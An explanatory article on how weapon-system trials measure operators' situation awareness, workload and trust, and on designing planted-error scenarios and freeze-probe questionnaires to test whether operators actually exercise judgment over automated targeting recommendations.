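# Measuring operator situation awareness, workload and trust in weapon-system trials

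## Why weapon trials measure the operator

Before fielding a weapon in which software does part of the work, armed forces often test it with the people who will operate it. In these human-in-the-loop trials, which may be simulated or live, the operators' behaviour is part of what is being tested. Besides counting hits and misses, experimenters commonly measure the operator's situation awareness (roughly, what the operator knows about what is going on), workload (how demanding the task is) and trust in the machine. Most of the methods come from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, and long predate the current debate over autonomous weapons. Because of that debate, the scores have a new use. The United States and several of its allies have committed themselves to keeping human judgment, oversight or control in decisions to use force, and an office that wants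 to field a weapon needs some evidence that it has kept this commitment.

### One engagement and its log

In an invented case, an operator at a console watches video from a drone over a road. The aid, the automated part that detects, classifies or recommends targets, draws a red box round a pickup truck and labels it hostile. The truck will reach a village in about eight seconds, after which the rules forbid a shot. Three seconds after the box appears, the operator presses "approve" and the weapon fires. The log records the aid's label, the time it appeared, the time of the approval and the operator's identity. This sequence is one engagement, meaning one decision to use or withhold a weapon against one target, with its result.

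Two different operators could have produced that log. One had followed the truck for ten minutes, had seen a gun mounted on the back, knew that no friendly patrol was on the road, and found the aid's label consistent with all of this. The other looked up, saw a red box and pressed. The reaction time doesn't help much to tell them apart, since three seconds is enough for someone who had nearly decided before the box appeared.

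American diplomats have made the same point about approval. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote the US delegation to the Group of Governmental Experts, the body in which states discuss autonomous weapons at the UN. The delegation said that an operator who has control over every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes recommended by the weapon system" would be exercising "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

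Even a longer log may not distinguish a careful operator from one who approves everything. Suppose the aid is right 97 times in 100, its errors are independent, and a trial contains 40 recommendations. The chance that the aid makes no errors is 0.97 to the power 40, or about 0.30, so in roughly three trials out of ten both operators would finish with 40 approvals. In about two trials out of three, the aid would make at most one error, and the careful operator would have at most one chance to respond differently.

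The outcome of an engagement also doesn't show whether the operator deliberated. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing on it. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. By this account, he based his decision on several sources that agreed, and it was still wrong. A good result can also occur without deliberation, as when an inattentive operator approves whatever a mostly reliable aid puts on the screen.

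### The requirements that create the demand

The main American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. According to the department's summary, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war. The weapon must also have demonstrated its performance "under realistic conditions", the requirement that most directly leads to trials.

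Anyone writing a test plan should check which version of the directive is in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security. Just Security, a law and policy site, still described the update as pending in late July. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary on 12 June to object that a hurried revision risked compressing testing or limiting commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. His letter also raised the issue of friendly fire caused by the targeting recommendations of decision-support systems, the kind of software in the pickup truck case.

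US officials chose the word "judgment" deliberately. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the officials thought "control" misleading and too restrictive, because it could imply that a weapon must depend on constant human input. In the American view, people can also exercise judgment through automation. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen describes an old example, the close-in weapons that defend ships against incoming threats. Operators set the speeds and angles of approach that count as a threat and then activate the weapon, which searches for, tracks and engages whatever fits. Much of any human judgment in this case comes before a target exists. A trial of such a weapon would therefore have to examine how operators choose the settings, when they switch it on and how they supervise it afterwards, whereas a trial of the truck case would examine the moment of approval.

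The directive is also ambiguous. A design that *allows* judgment may satisfy its sentence about design even if nobody exercises judgment when the weapon is used. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 has stronger wording, which would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". To meet the directive's wording, a trial might only need to show that operators had the time, information and authority to refuse. Under the Senate wording, a trial would need evidence of how operators used them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House subcommittee proposal that would also cover earlier stages of the process, including systems for operational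 planning, target development and "engagement recommendation".

The usual phrase in the UN talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is "meaningful human control". By April 2026 the talks had run for more than a dozen years, and Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, put the odds of states soon adopting common measures at "slim to none". He blames much of this on the word "meaningful". Some who want a total ban take it to mean a hand on the trigger. Others would spread control across everyone who helped build and deploy the weapon, so that an engineer exercises some control by coding a targeting function. Allies use other phrases. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO.

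None of these phrases gives a tester a passing score. For a tester, Holland Michel's more useful complaint is that a person can have all the equipment of control without being obliged to use it. His example is "a kill-switch that you'll never touch". He would prefer "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted. He calls this a measurable standard but offers no way to measure it. He does suggest questions that investigators might ask after an incident, such as whether the user was attentive and whether the user trusted the AI uncritically or dismissed it blindly. Human-factors researchers already had instruments for closely related questions.

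### Situation awareness, workload and trust

Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and anticipating what they will do next. The term came from military aviation, and testers most often use a three-level model by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) illustrates the model with an air traffic controller, who perceives where the aircraft are (level 1), comprehends where they intend to go and what the weather means for them (level 2), and projects whether two courses will cross (level 3). For the operator watching the pickup truck, the levels would be seeing the truck and the object on its back, understanding that the object is a gun and that the truck is not friendly, and foreseeing that it will be among houses in eight seconds. The operator needs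 to know what the task depends on, not everything on the screen.

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity, so the same console can overload a novice and leave an expert with time to spare. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, where designers needed to know whether a crew could cope with the demands of a new flight deck. In a weapon trial, the concern is usually that an operator watching six feeds has no capacity left to check the aid's label on any of them, but having almost nothing to do for two hours may also be a problem.

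Trust is an operator's attitude that an automated aid will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Psychologists first studied trust between people. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers began studying it in operators supervising automatic controllers, because these operators sometimes left good automation off or bad automation running. An operator who distrusts a reliable aid loses its help, but more trust is not always better, because an operator who trusts a poor aid passes on its mistakes.

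Situation awareness, workload and trust are connected, and automation can affect each of them. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* cites an experiment in which operators had lower level 2 awareness, meaning they understood the situation less well, under full automation than under partial automation or none. This is a problem for any policy that relies on a person to catch the machine's errors, and it is a good reason to measure the operator of an automated weapon instead of assuming that they understand what is on the console.

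### Where the measurements take place

The value of a trial score depends a good deal on the setting. In a laboratory simulation, participants do a computer version of the task and may be students or civilians with no military training. The experimenters control nearly everything. They can show the same truck to sixty people, make the aid wrong on purpose, pause the simulation, and know exactly what was on the road. The drawback is that everyone involved knows a mistake won't kill anyone.

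In soldier experiments, trained troops use a prototype, in the field or in a simulator, while its designers can still change it. The troops know the rules of engagement and have habits that students lack. However, these experiments tend to have few participants, and the prototype may change from week to week, so scores from March and June may come from different versions.

Operational testing comes last and puts representative users on realistic missions. For most systems, it is the evaluators' final chance to find a problem before the system goes to units. Measurement is also hardest at this stage. Good measures of situation awareness often require pausing the operation, or at least having accurate records of what happened soon enough afterwards to compare with what the operator believed. Testers are reluctant to pause a mission whose value lies in its realism. *Scientific Measurement of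 Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* finds that situation awareness is measured inconsistently and rarely objectively in these tests. It attributes this partly to the demand for combat realism and partly to disagreement among testers about what situation awareness is.

Even a realistic test differs from war. Schraagen borrows a warning about the gap between "the demonstration and the real thing", and points out that companies did most of their testing of self-driving cars in sunny California and Arizona. He is concerned with the machine, but I expect the warning applies to operators too.

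An operator who checks every label during a two-day test, with evaluators watching, may not do so in the fifth week of a campaign. A trial at the console also leaves out other people involved in targeting. Schraagen notes that the drone crews in Afghanistan often fired at targets somebody else had designated, and that deliberate targeting can involve hundreds of people over months.

### What it means for a score to be valid

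Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. A measure must first be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when testers repeat it, and sensitive, meaning it separates high levels from low. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable and sensitive, but it gives the wrong weight.

Suppose the operator in the truck case correctly answers nine out of ten factual questions about the road. Before relying on that score, a tester needs to know whether it reflects situation awareness or something else, such as a good memory or easy questions. Similarly, critics of one popular questionnaire, on which operators rate their own situation awareness, argue that it largely measures workload.

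Even if the score reflects awareness, it may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* describes good awareness as making good decisions more likely without guaranteeing them. Testers also can't infer awareness from performance alone, because an operator with a very poor picture of the road will still approve the right target whenever the aid happens to be right.

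How well a test score supports a conclusion depends on the conclusion. Suppose operators with a new display score nine out of ten on questions about the situation, while operators with an old display average six on the same questions in comparable conditions. This is decent support for the claim that the new display gives operators a better picture of the situation. It is much weaker support for the claim that operators of this weapon exercise judgment over the use of force, because the questions didn't test what they do with that picture.

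An operator could know exactly where the truck is, have attention to spare and trust the aid about as much as it deserves, and still press the button because a red box appeared. Awareness, workload and trust describe the operator's condition, whereas judgment is the act of weighing the facts against the rules, so that the operator would have decided otherwise had the facts been different. How far can measurements of the operator's condition show that the operator exercised judgment?

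## Defining exercised judgment and building scenarios that test it

Suppose that in a trial of the truck console, operators answered 85% of the questions about the road correctly, rated their workload as moderate and said they trusted the aid fairly well. They also approved two of the six recommendations that the test team had deliberately made wrong. One evaluator calls this a pass because the operators knew what was going on. Another calls it a failure because they approved a third of the wrongful strikes. Both have read the data correctly, but they disagree about what the trial was meant to test, which nobody wrote down beforehand.

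Official texts do not settle what counts as exercised judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on autonomous weapons quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate", the key word in the American standard, "a flexible term" with no single level that fits every case. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, lists as a challenge that the department's measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". A test team therefore has to write its own definition, and should do so before it chooses instruments. A team that starts with a situation awareness test will tend to equate judgment with awareness, because that is what it can score.

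### Five conditions

For the purposes of a trial, an operator exercised judgment over an engagement if they met five conditions:

1. The operator had the relevant facts. In the truck case, the gun, the distance to the village and the position of friendly patrols reached the operator by screen or radio before the approval.
2. The operator understood those facts and the aid's limits. They realised that the object on the truck was a gun, and they knew, say, that the aid often mistakes drilling equipment for guns at dusk.
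3. The operator had the time and authority to refuse. How much time is enough depends on how long they have been watching the truck. Authority means a working "refuse" button and a commander who won't punish anyone for using it.
4. The operator weighed the case against the rules of engagement, the orders that say when they may use force.
5. The operator would have decided otherwise had the facts differed. If the object had been a length of pipe, they would have refused.

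The table below grades how much evidence each common instrument can give on each condition. The last row covers scenarios that differ in one respect. These include planted errors, where experimenters deliberately make the aid wrong to see whether the operator notices and acts.

| Instrument | Had the facts | Understood them and the aid's limits | Could refuse | Weighed the rules | Would have decided otherwise |
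|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console log and screen recording | Strong | None | Some | None | None |
| Factual questions during the task | Strong | Strong | None | None | None |
| Workload questionnaire | None | None | Some | None | None |
| Trust questionnaire | None | Some | None | None | None |
| Interview after the engagement | Some | Some | Some | Weak | Weak |
| Paired scenarios, including planted errors | Weak | Some | Strong | Some | Some |

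The two right-hand columns are nearly empty because weighing a case against the rules produces almost no observable evidence at the console. Testers can ask about it afterwards, but an operator who approved on reflex can still give an excellent account a minute later by citing the gun that really was on the truck. Having operators explain their reasoning as they work reduces the influence of hindsight, but it slows them down in a task where seconds matter.

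It's probably better to keep the facts the same and change the rules. On Monday, operators may fire at any armed vehicle approaching the village. On Tuesday, they may fire only at a vehicle that has already fired. If operators give the same answer about the same truck on both days, either they forgot the new rule or the rules had little effect on their decision.

It is even harder to find out whether an operator would have decided differently if the facts had been different, because each engagement happens only once. Testers can't rerun those eight seconds with a pipe on the truck instead of a gun and an operator who doesn't remember the gun. They can only run a very similar case and infer from it how that operator tends to decide.

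### Attempts to make human control measurable

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, take the idea of testing control by changing the facts from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and explain it with a tennis match. A viewer leaves a Wimbledon final with Federer close to winning, comes back, sees him serve for the match and switches off. Rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win. The viewer's belief that Federer won is true and reasonable, but they would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Similarly, an operator's approval can be correct even though the operator would also have approved if the facts had made approval wrong.

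Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system's behaviour to follow the relevant human reasons as well as the facts, a condition they call tracking. In their military example, the test is whether a system would report children at the target if they were there, and not if they weren't. Replacing a gun with a pipe in a scenario tests whether an operator's decisions follow the facts. Replacing one day's rules with another's tests, roughly, whether the decisions follow the reasons.

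They also describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. It scored well by relying on the wrong cue, and operators can do the same. An operator who refuses whenever the aid displays low confidence will catch many of its errors without looking at the road. A trial should therefore include some errors that the aid makes with high confidence, and some changes that shouldn't affect the decision, such as a different truck colour.

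The tracking condition doesn't show whether the operator exercised judgment. It applies to the whole decision-making system, and the human reasons that the system follows may be those of designers, legislators or policymakers. A weapon could therefore satisfy the condition even if its operator contributes nothing. To support a claim about operators, a trial has to apply the test to the operators themselves.

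Military researchers have mostly concentrated on whether people are in a position to decide. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes three measures. "Experienced" control is how far people feel in control, which researchers can measure with questionnaires and interviews. "Moral ability" is whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and situation awareness. For "values evaluation", researchers ask people afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. Moral ability covers much of the first three conditions above. The values measure comes closer to weighing, but people may approve of a decision because it turned out well.

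The same researchers, at the Dutch research institute TNO, tried out part of this approach with eight soldiers. Each walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats, as part of a team of three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots. Participants said that not knowing what a robot was doing out of sight weakened their sense of control. Several thought human control was important but didn't want the extra workload of approving many of the robot's actions. The team turned these findings into design requirements for the next version. The findings can't show whether soldiers exercise judgment over an engagement, because the robots were unarmed and the aim was to collect early reactions.

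The British researchers Boardman and McNeish give a longer list in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. It has six dimensions of control, which a NATO team developed: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. All are matters of degree, which makes them suitable for testing. The paper also discusses "nominal" control, an illusion of control that arises when people have too little time, understanding or influence to affect what the system does. The six dimensions are a good way to detect nominal control, but they are less useful for detecting when an operator has plenty of time and influence and doesn't use them.

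The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* similarly interprets the American standard as requiring that people retain the *ability* to understand, intervene in and override a weapon.

Specialists don't share a vocabulary for the subject. In 2024, researchers in the Netherlands and Australia asked twelve experts in philosophy, engineering, human factors and military affairs to compare eight human-machine systems, from an ordinary car to a loitering munition. The experts came up with 156 points of comparison. Even after the researchers merged similar ones, none came up in all twelve interviews, and trust was among those the experts applied least consistently. NATO's Science and Technology Organization was still calling for "robust evaluation metrics" for human control in its summary of the symposium where Boardman and McNeish presented their paper.

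### The view that judgment happens earlier

Some experts would say that an operator trial is the wrong place to look for human judgment. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, says that human judgment lies in the decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. It argues that talk of a human "in the loop" falsely implies constant tactical oversight, which even existing conventional weapons don't have. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes judgment as shared among developers, commanders and operators, and suggests that operators in some ways have the least control. Developers choose the training data and design the display. Commanders decide where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what. The operator then has to keep up with a machine, often while tired or overloaded.

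Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that soldiers can train themselves to make rule-of-thumb decisions faster, but that nobody can speed up slow, reflective reasoning in the same way. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what doctors should do once they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would get to know a weapon through simulations, exercises and trials, then set out in advance what it may do. A simulator could slow down a very fast system so that commanders could work through each of its decisions, or speed up one that patrols the ocean for months.

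This view is clearly right for some weapons. Boardman and McNeish point out that control in advance may be the only feasible kind when an enemy jams communications, when the weapon must respond faster than a person can, or when there are more systems than people can supervise. A ship's close-in weapon is one such weapon.

The truck case is different because the office would cite the operator's approval itself as the human judgment. There's also a limit to what anyone can decide in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that earlier control allows more time for moral thought but relies on less accurate information about the context. They would make as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keep real-time control for late adjustments. A commander can order that nobody fires if civilians appear, but someone still has to notice the family stepping into the road. Just Security also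 lists ending an engagement that risks breaking the law of war as one of the operator's own tasks.

So the office should say before the trial starts whose judgment it is relying on. If it names the commander, the same definition still works, but the testers need different participants. They could give commanders two requests to deploy the weapon that are identical except that one is for market day in the village. A commander who authorises the same area and hours in both cases has not clearly weighed anything. But an office that names the operator in its test plan, and switches to the commander only after operators have approved a string of planted errors, has changed its claim to fit the result.

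### Building the scenarios

American testers have an official reason to plant errors. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate the user's ability "to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" and how well the user can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. An aid that is right 97 times in 100 will give testers few chances to observe users reacting to unexpected behavior unless they plant errors. The manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so a team testing an aid built on a language model could use it only as a guide.

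The team first records the ground truth, meaning what is really on the road and what the rules permit. Two military lawyers and an experienced commander might then judge every scenario separately, using only what an operator could have known at the time. If they disagree, the scenario has no right answer to score operators against. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell such a case from Afghanistan, in which Taliban fighters shoot from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside, and the soldiers can destroy the building, enter it or withdraw. This scenario would suit an interview about operators' reasons, but it shouldn't count towards an error rate.

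The share of real targets also affects the results more than one might expect. Suppose the aid correctly labels 95% of hostile vehicles and wrongly labels 5% of harmless ones as hostile. If 500 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile, the aid draws 500 red boxes and 25 of them are wrong, or one in 20. If only 100 are hostile, it draws 140 red boxes and 45 are wrong, nearly one in three. The operator's job therefore changes even though the aid is the same. A high share of real targets also encourages operators to say yes out of habit. The share in the trial should be based on the missions for which the armed force wants the weapon.

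The planted errors should be of several kinds, because an operator may be good at catching one and blind to another:

- Wrong identity. The aid labels a farmer's truck, or a friendly one, as hostile. To catch this, the operator has to check the label against the video.
- Civilians arriving late. The truck really is hostile, but a bus pulls up beside it four seconds after the red box appears. The operator has to keep looking after having more or less decided.
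- A lawful target that has become unlawful. The fighters get out, drop their weapons and raise their hands. The aid still recommends an attack, and the label was correct a moment ago.

An operator who checks only whether a target is really a hostile truck will do well at catching wrong identities but may approve every other kind of error. Testers should therefore report results for each kind of error separately.

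Each planted error needs a matching case in which the aid is right, with the same road and light, a similar truck and the same time limit. Without these matches, an operator who refused everything would stop every planted error and appear to have excellent judgment. Operators may recognise a scene they saw an hour earlier, so the team can show the two versions a day apart and change some irrelevant details, or show each version to different operators. Using different operators avoids the memory problem, but the result then describes the group and can't show that any one person would have decided differently between the two versions.

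Operators should know that the aid can be wrong, as they would in service, but not when or how often. If the team edits video to add a bus, it should also edit the matching video, or operators may learn to spot the editing. The staff in the room shouldn't know which case is coming either, because they could reveal it through their behavior, such as by leaning forward.

Time limits should come from recorded exercises or operations with similar weapons, and should cover fast engagements as well as typical ones. A generous limit lets operators check things they would never have time to check in service. Running some of the same scenarios with no limit, using other operators, can help show why operators wrongly approve an engagement. If the operators without a limit correctly refuse an engagement that the time-limited operators approve, the problem is time. If both groups approve it, the problem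 is the information, the training or their understanding of the rules.

### How often the aid should be wrong

If three in every 100 recommendations are errors, a trial with 60 planted errors needs 2,000 recommendations, which would take almost 67 hours at the console at two minutes each. A team with a week on the range will be tempted to show only the 60 errors and 60 matching cases.

Operators learn from what the aid does. Someone who has seen three wrong boxes in ten minutes starts checking every box, and will catch errors they would have let through in their third month with an aid that is nearly always right. They may also start to refuse good recommendations. The trial would then measure how people behave with an unreliable aid, although the armed force plans to field a fairly reliable one.

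Spreading the errors out helps keep operators from expecting them. For example, twenty operators could each see 100 recommendations, three of them wrong, in a little over three hours. The first error should come after a long run of correct recommendations, at a different point for each operator. Anyone who spots it will be on guard afterwards, so responses to the first error are the best evidence in the trial, and testers should report them separately from responses to later errors. If operators reject more correct recommendations as the session goes on, that is another sign of suspicion. If the schedule forces a higher error rate, testers should report that rate and treat the share of errors caught as a likely upper limit on what operators would catch if errors were rarer.

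### How many planted errors are enough

Operators who stop all 20 planted errors in a trial may still miss errors at other times. A group that misses one error in ten, on average, has about a 12% chance of stopping all 20, since 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% upper bound, the true miss rate at which a perfect record would happen only one time in 20. For 20 errors, the bound is about 14%, the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05. When the record is perfect, three divided by the number of errors approximates the bound.

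| Planted errors | Upper bound if operators miss none | Upper bound if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, operators need to stop all of 299 planted errors. If they miss one, the trial needs 473. The same calculation applies to each kind of error separately. If a trial splits 60 errors evenly among wrong identities, late-arriving civilians and targets that have become unlawful, each kind has only 20, and a perfect score shows only that its miss rate is below 14%.

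Whether a 14% miss rate is acceptable depends on how much harm the misses would cause. An aid that is right 97% of the time makes about 30 errors in 1,000 recommendations. If operators miss 14% of those errors, about four wrongful strikes go ahead. At a 1% miss rate, about one wrongful strike would go ahead in every 3,300 recommendations. The office should decide which of these rates it could accept before the team sets the size of the trial.

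The figures in the table also assume that the cases are independent, which they aren't if the same few people supply them all. Suppose one operator in ten never checks the label and misses every planted error, while the other nine catch everything, so the true miss rate is 10%. In a trial with six operators and ten planted errors each, the chance that all six check the label is 0.9 to the power 6, or 53%. More than half of such trials would therefore end with a perfect 60 out of 60 and an apparent upper bound of 4.9% on the miss rate. With 60 operators and one error each, the chance of a perfect record would be about 0.2%.

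Statisticians make a rough correction with the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per operator and *r* measures how alike one operator's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different operators' results) to 1 (identical). With ten cases per operator and an *r* of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 60 cases are worth about 16 independent ones, and the bound after a perfect score rises from 4.9% to about 17%. With 20 operators and three cases each, the same 60 are worth about 38, and the bound is just under 8%. The team can't estimate *r* from a perfect record, because operators who never miss don't differ from one another. It has to take a value from earlier trials of similar consoles, or choose a cautious one and write it into the test plan.

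## Measuring situation awareness during a trial

When an operator approves a planted error, the log doesn't show why. If a minibus full of civilians has pulled up behind the truck, for example, the operator may have missed it, or may have seen it and pressed "approve" anyway. The most direct way to find out is to stop the simulation at that moment and ask the operator what is on the road.

The standard method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in the late 1980s. Testers freeze a simulation without warning (a "freeze probe"), blank the displays, ask the operator factual questions and check the answers against the simulation's record. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, drew together 14 earlier reviews covering 38 tools and found the most evidence of validity for SAGAT.

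### From task analysis to score

Testers first work out what the operator needs to know. In a goal-directed task analysis, they interview experienced operators, list their goals and the decisions each goal involves, and identify what someone must perceive, understand and anticipate to make each decision. One goal in the truck case is to avoid harming civilians. To decide whether anyone is too close, the operator has to know who is near the truck, how far the weapon's effects reach and where everyone will be when the weapon lands.

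The analysis can take a lot of work. For *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (2021), Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues drew up 298 candidate items from some 200 papers, reports and air force manuals. Instructor pilots removed duplicates, 61 fighter pilots rated the remaining items for importance, and eleven weapons instructors and test pilots settled the final list. A team testing a weapon would also want a military lawyer at this stage, since operators may not think to list every fact the rules depend on.

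Next, the testers write the questions. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, these should be clear, cover only what matters to the operator's awareness, and have answers that are plainly right or wrong. The sample set below is for a freeze three seconds after the red box appears. In this invented mission, a strike is unlawful if the truck is in the village or if a civilian is inside the weapon's effect radius, the distance within which the weapon can injure people. An asterisk marks the facts an operator must know to tell whether the strike is lawful.

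| No. | Level | Question | Correct answer at this freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceive | Where is the truck? Mark it on the blank map. | At the bend, within 50 metres |
| 2 | Perceive | What is on the back of the truck? | A mounted gun |
| 3* | Perceive | Who or what else is inside the weapon's effect radius? | A white minibus |
| 4 | Perceive | How confident was the aid in its label? | 71%, within 5 points |
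| 5* | Understand | Does this truck count as a target under today's rules? | Yes |
| 6 | Understand | How often is the aid wrong when it shows that confidence at dusk? | About half the time |
| 7* | Understand | Could a shot now hit a friendly patrol? | No, the nearest is 900 metres away |
| 8* | Understand | What two things would make a strike on this truck unlawful? | The truck being in the village, or a civilian inside the radius |
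| 9 | Anticipate | In how many seconds will the truck reach the village? | Five, within two seconds |
| 10* | Anticipate | Where will the truck be when a weapon fired now lands? | Still outside the village |

Questions 4 and 6 both concern how sure the aid is. An operator may remember the 71% on the screen without knowing that the aid does much worse at dusk. Question 3 is open-ended because "Is there a minibus near the truck?" would give the answer away. Yes-or-no questions also reward guessing, since someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score about 75%. As with planted errors, the team needs matching cases, so some freezes must occur when the radius is empty.

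Operators shouldn't be able to predict a freeze, but purely random timing works badly in weapon trials because engagements are so short. Ten eight-second engagements take up only 80 seconds of a two-hour session, and twenty random freezes have about an 80% chance of missing them all. The team can instead pick random moments within some of the engagements and add other freezes in quiet periods, so that operators don't learn to expect one after every red box.

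Scielzo, Wilson and Larson (2019) illustrate the rest of the procedure in *Towards the Development of an Automated, Real-Time, Objective Measure of Situation Awareness*. Forty people, from F/A-18 pilots to novices, used a mixed-reality F/A-18 trainer to intercept another aircraft and identify it by its markings. The experimenters had 27 questions: ten on perception, such as the pilot's airspeed; twelve on comprehension, such as what the bank angle meant for the intercept; and five on projection, such as when the pilot would be within a mile. They froze the flight about a third and two-thirds of the way through, blacked out the view and read the questions aloud, which they had designed to take about two minutes. Two instructor pilots later worked out the correct answers from recordings and graded each response as good, acceptable or unacceptable.

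The F/A-18 pilots averaged 74 out of 100 on the first flight and 84 on the second, while the novices averaged 50 and then 62. But both flights used the same mission and the same freezes, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing what the experimenters would ask. The groups' scores on the projection questions didn't differ significantly, which may only mean that five questions were too few. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), Smith, Endsley and Clark made it harder to prepare by drawing 18 questions at random from a bank of 91 at each freeze.

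How researchers use SAGAT affects the results. Moens and colleagues report that it detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate analysis of levels or questions.

### When nine out of ten is a failing score

An operator who misses only question 3 of the ten scores 90%. They know about the gun, the rules and the time left, but they think nobody else is near the truck. Given what they believe, they would be right to approve the strike, but it would hit the minibus.

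A second operator sees the minibus but thinks the truck is twelve seconds from the village, and also scores 90%. Breaking the scores down by level doesn't help. The first operator gets 75% for perception and full marks for understanding and anticipation, while the second looks worse, with only 50% for anticipation. Weighting the questions doesn't solve the problem either. If question 3 counts five times as much as any other, the first operator's score falls to 9 out of 14, or 64%, but someone who sees the minibus and misses all five questions without an asterisk gets the same score.

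It's better to score the must-know questions separately and require operators to get all of them right. If operators answer each of the five correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, their average score will be 90% but they will have all five right at only 59% of freezes. At the other 41%, they would lack at least one fact they needed.

The report should also give the result for each must-know question across all operators. If twenty operators each score 90%, they may have missed twenty different things, or they may all have missed the minibus. In the second case, the problem is probably in the display or the training.

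However, separate scores are less reliable than a total. *Measures of Situation Awareness* (Fracker, 1991), a US Air Force review, generally recommends totals because adding up related answers evens out random error, whereas differences between closely related scores are mostly noise. A score from a single question is also imprecise. If operators notice the minibus at 18 of 20 freezes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so a team that cares about the minibus needs more freezes with civilians in the radius.

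### Whether freezes change what operators do

Endsley tested whether the freezes disturb performance. In a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), she describes an experiment in which six former military fighter pilots each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled enemies. In five missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In another five, they thought there might be one, but none came. In the remaining five, they expected a freeze, and the simulation stopped for two minutes at a random point. This design separates the effect of a freeze from the effect of expecting one. She found no significant difference in kills or losses.

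In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley concluded from two studies that the questioning was not intrusive. She also found in early work that operators could answer questions for five or six minutes without memory decay becoming a problem.

But the fighter experiment was small. If pilots lost their aircraft in 30% of undisturbed missions, then with 30 independent missions per condition, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if freezes raised the loss rate to about 65%. Later evidence is mixed. Moens and colleagues cite a count in which none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance, although other reviews they cover call it intrusive. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment by McGowan and Banbury in which interruptions worsened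 performance. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Endsley, who invented SAGAT.

In a weapon trial, questioning operators during a freeze creates a more specific risk that kills and losses wouldn't reveal. An operator who has just been asked who is inside the effect radius will probably check the radius next time, so their later responses to planted errors will look better than they would in service. The safest solution is to end the scenario at the freeze and use different operators for the freezes and the planted errors.

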